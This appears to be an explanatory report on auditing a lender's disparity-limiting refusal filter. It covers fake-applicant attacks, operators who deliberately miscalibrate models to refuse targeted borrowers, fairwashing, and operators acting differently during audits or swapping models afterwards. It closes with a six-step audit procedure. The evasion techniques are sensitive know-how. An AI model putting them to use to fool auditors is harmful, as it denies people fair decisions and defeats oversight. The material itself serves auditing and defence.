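Verifying identity works best against fake applicants. The lender can wait to count a decision until it has confirmed that the applicant exists and hasn't already applied. Verification helps less against false group labels, because identity documents may show sex but usually not race. The lender can still record each applicant's group before running the model and reject later changes.

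Rate limits stop a crude attack. If a lender has 900 applicants a month from group A and approves half of them, it approves about 15 a day, so 111 approvals in one day would stand out. But an attacker who spread those 111 over a month would add fewer than four a day.

A moving window reduces the number of fake approvals the attack needs but shortens its effect. With a window of 1,000 answers per group, about 100 fake approvals use up the margin no matter how long the filter has been running, and they leave the window after another 1,000 answers in group A. If the counts never reset, the attack takes 1,111 fake approvals once each group has 10,000 answers.

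Randomised refusal removes the sharp limit that an attacker can aim for. If the filter follows the earlier rule, refusing 25% of gap-widening decisions at 5 points and all of them at 10, the attacker needs about 200 fake applications to push the gap to 9 points, compared with 87 under the ordinary rule. But the lender would refuse a quarter of those decisions even when nobody was attacking it.

### Refusing unwanted people in the name of caution

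The operator has more power over refusals than any outsider. *ATRO* (2020), a paper on models that reject suspicious inputs, warned that abstaining on a particular group could encourage unfair decisions. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) showed how an operator could do this deliberately. In its example, a lender avoids openly denying certain applicants by having its system label them "uncertain" and sending them into a review so demanding that many give up. Regulators therefore see few denials.

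To build such a model, the operator trains it normally for most people. For the targeted people, training moves the model's probabilities towards an even split but leaves the correct answer slightly ahead, at about 60% with the setting used for loan data. The model still predicts correctly, but a rule that abstains below 70% confidence would refuse most of the targeted people.

The attack in the loan test targeted people under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted a home improvement loan, about 2% of the data. Overall accuracy was 91.7% before the attack and 91.8% after it, so an accuracy audit would not have detected it.

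The attack disturbs the model's calibration, or how well its confidence matches its accuracy. When a model is 60% confident, about 60% of its predictions should be correct, but for the targeted borrowers 94% were. Confidential Guardian, the proposed check, sorts people in a reference dataset into bands by the model's confidence and compares confidence with accuracy in each band. In the band where the attack had placed its targets, the two differed by 11 percentage points for loans and by 33 for a model that estimated age from photographs and had been trained to report low confidence for white men.

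The operator runs the check as a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement about secret data without revealing the data. The operator first commits to a model, so it cannot substitute another during the check. It then proves that this model's calibration error is below a set tolerance in every band of the reference data. The proof took about 0.4 seconds per person for the loan model and more than five minutes per photograph for the model that estimated age.

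The check can miss an attack if the reference data include too few of the targeted people, and a model that hasn't been manipulated can fail because it is poorly calibrated. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an auditor might allow an average error of 0.01 to 0.03. The attacked loan model averaged 0.029, so an auditor who looked only at the average could have passed it. The comparison in each band is therefore essential.

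### Why a disparity filter needs a different check

A calibration check wouldn't detect misuse of a filter based on disparity. The filter doesn't use the model's confidence, so the model can be perfectly calibrated while the operator withholds answers from people it dislikes and records "margin reached" as the reason. The commitment to a fixed model still stops the operator from blaming a refusal on a prediction the model never made.

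The auditor also has a more exact test available. Given the counts at the moment of a query, the margin either required a refusal or it didn't, and anyone with the log can redo the arithmetic. (A filter that also favours uncertain cases needs both checks.)

An operator that controls the order of processing can still cheat without breaking the rule. Suppose the filter has to refuse 100 of group A's 540 approvals in a month, and 150 of the 540 come from a neighbourhood the lender would rather not serve. The lender could process those 150 applications only when the gap is at its limit, so that all 100 refusals fall on them. Each refusal would pass the recalculation, and group A's overall figures would look normal, but the neighbourhood would lose two thirds of its approvals.

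### Fairwashing

Making a system look fairer than it is is called fairwashing. Early work concerned explanations. *Fairwashing* (2019) showed that a company could explain an unfair model with a simple set of rules that mostly matches its decisions but looks fairer. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that such explanations can also justify later decisions about other people, and even decisions by other models, which makes them hard to detect.

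Selecting the data is a closer parallel to a refusal filter. In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) studied companies that choose which records to show an auditor. On US income data, one group's rate of positive predictions was 67% of the other's. A manipulated sample of a tenth of the records raised this ratio to up to 95% while passing all seven statistical tests of whether it represented the full data. With a fifth of the records, the highest undetected ratio was 84%. Lafargue and colleagues therefore recommend large samples, several different tests and, where possible, access to the full data.

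Approval rates among answered applicants leave out everyone the filter refused, so publishing only the gap between those rates misleads readers even if the lender has followed its rule exactly. A dishonest lender could halve its 20-point gap without refusing anyone by inventing 180 approved applicants in group B, which would raise that group's recorded approval rate from 40% to 50%.

Operators can also behave differently during a test. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite a Reuters report that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to find scam adverts, then removed the adverts those searches would find. They calculate that in an audit of 400 people, split equally between two groups, changing two answers hides one percentage point of disparity. If one group has 40 people, changing one answer is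 enough.

Their remedy is for the auditor to make the operator answer a much larger set of cases and read only a sample, without revealing which cases are in it. The auditor also plants queries with known answers. In their calculations for three datasets, hiding the sample often roughly doubled the chance of detecting manipulation, assuming that the operator wants to be fairly sure of passing. The method suits a model that always gives the same person the same answer. A filter that keeps running counts does not always do so, so an auditor could use the method to test the model but not the refusals.

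An operator can pass an audit and then switch models. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much the gap could grow if the new model had to agree with the old one only on the audited people. For the lender's 1,800 applicants, with approval rates of 60% and 40%, their formula shows that the gap could still grow by 36 points after an audit of 400 people, however well the auditor chooses them. This is a worst case, which assumes the operator can build any model.

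Cryptographic certificates don't solve the problem if the operator knows the test data in advance. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, built a model that was over 99% accurate on the audit data and less than 30% accurate on fresh data. They found that six of nine published certification schemes were at least partly vulnerable. *FairZK* (2025) describes a design in which customers can verify that the certified model decided their case, but this check wouldn't show whether a filter placed after the model had withheld answers properly.

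### An audit procedure

The best evidence is a record of real queries that the operator can't secretly edit. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) proposes creating one by having the customer sign each query and the operator sign each answer. The customer then sends the auditor a short code computed from both, which doesn't reveal the query or answer but exposes any later change to them. This lets the auditor verify the disparity on real queries without seeing them. Franzese and colleagues assume that nobody creates fake customers and that customers don't falsify their data, so the operator still needs defences against both.

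For a refusal filter, customers need receipts for refusals as well as answers. Each log entry should contain:

- the times when the query arrived and when the system processed it;
- the applicant's group, where the label came from and when the operator recorded it;
- the model's decision, including any decision the filter withheld;
- the counts before and after, with the margin, cold-start setting and model version in force;
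- the filter's result and any later decision by a reviewer or second model.

With these records, the auditor can run six tests:

1. **Match the log to the outside world.** Compare it with customers' receipts, verified identities and the loans actually made. Missing entries, group labels changed after the model ran, and approved applicants who don't seem to exist all signal a fault.

2. **Recalculate every result in the recorded order.** The ordinary filter involves no chance, so a single unexplained mismatch is a fault. For randomised refusal, the log must also include the random numbers. The auditor should compare arrival and processing times too, because an operator that repeatedly delays one kind of applicant may be choosing whom to refuse.

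3. **Recompute the disparity over everyone who asked.** Do this once with refusals counted as no approval, and again with the final decisions. If the final gap is still close to the model's own, a claim that the filter has narrowed the disparity is false, even if the code is working correctly.

4. **Replay the queries in shuffled order.** Run the model's decisions through a copy of the filter 1,000 times. In the neighbourhood example, about 95% of replays should refuse between 20 and 36 of the 150 approvals, so 100 refusals would be strong evidence of a fault. Because the mix of applicants can change innocently over a month, the auditor should also try shuffling only within each day or week.

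5. **Break coverage down by group and outcome.** With two groups, two outcomes and group A consistently ahead, only group A's approvals and group B's denials should be missing. Refusals of any other kind signal a fault, unless the cold start was too short. The auditor should then divide the missing approvals by neighbourhood, age and type of loan, since a filter can treat the groups as designed and still be aimed at people within them.

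6. **Test matched pairs.** Give two copies of the system, with identical counts, a pair of applications that differ only in neighbourhood. If the model makes the same decision for both but the filter refuses only one, the filter is using information it shouldn't. For a pair that differs only in group, different results can be correct, but they must match the formula. A filter that releases group A's approval and refuses group B's while group A is ahead has a fault.

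The auditor should also plant some pairs among the live queries, in case the operator behaves differently on a test copy. If the operator mishandles a random 5% of cases, five planted queries have a 23% chance of catching it and 50 have a 92% chance, according to the detection formula of Godinot and colleagues, provided the operator can't recognise them. The auditor has to work out each query's expected result from the log, because it depends on the counts at that moment. Afterwards, the operator should remove the planted queries from the counts, since enough test approvals in group A would use up the margin as an attacker's would.
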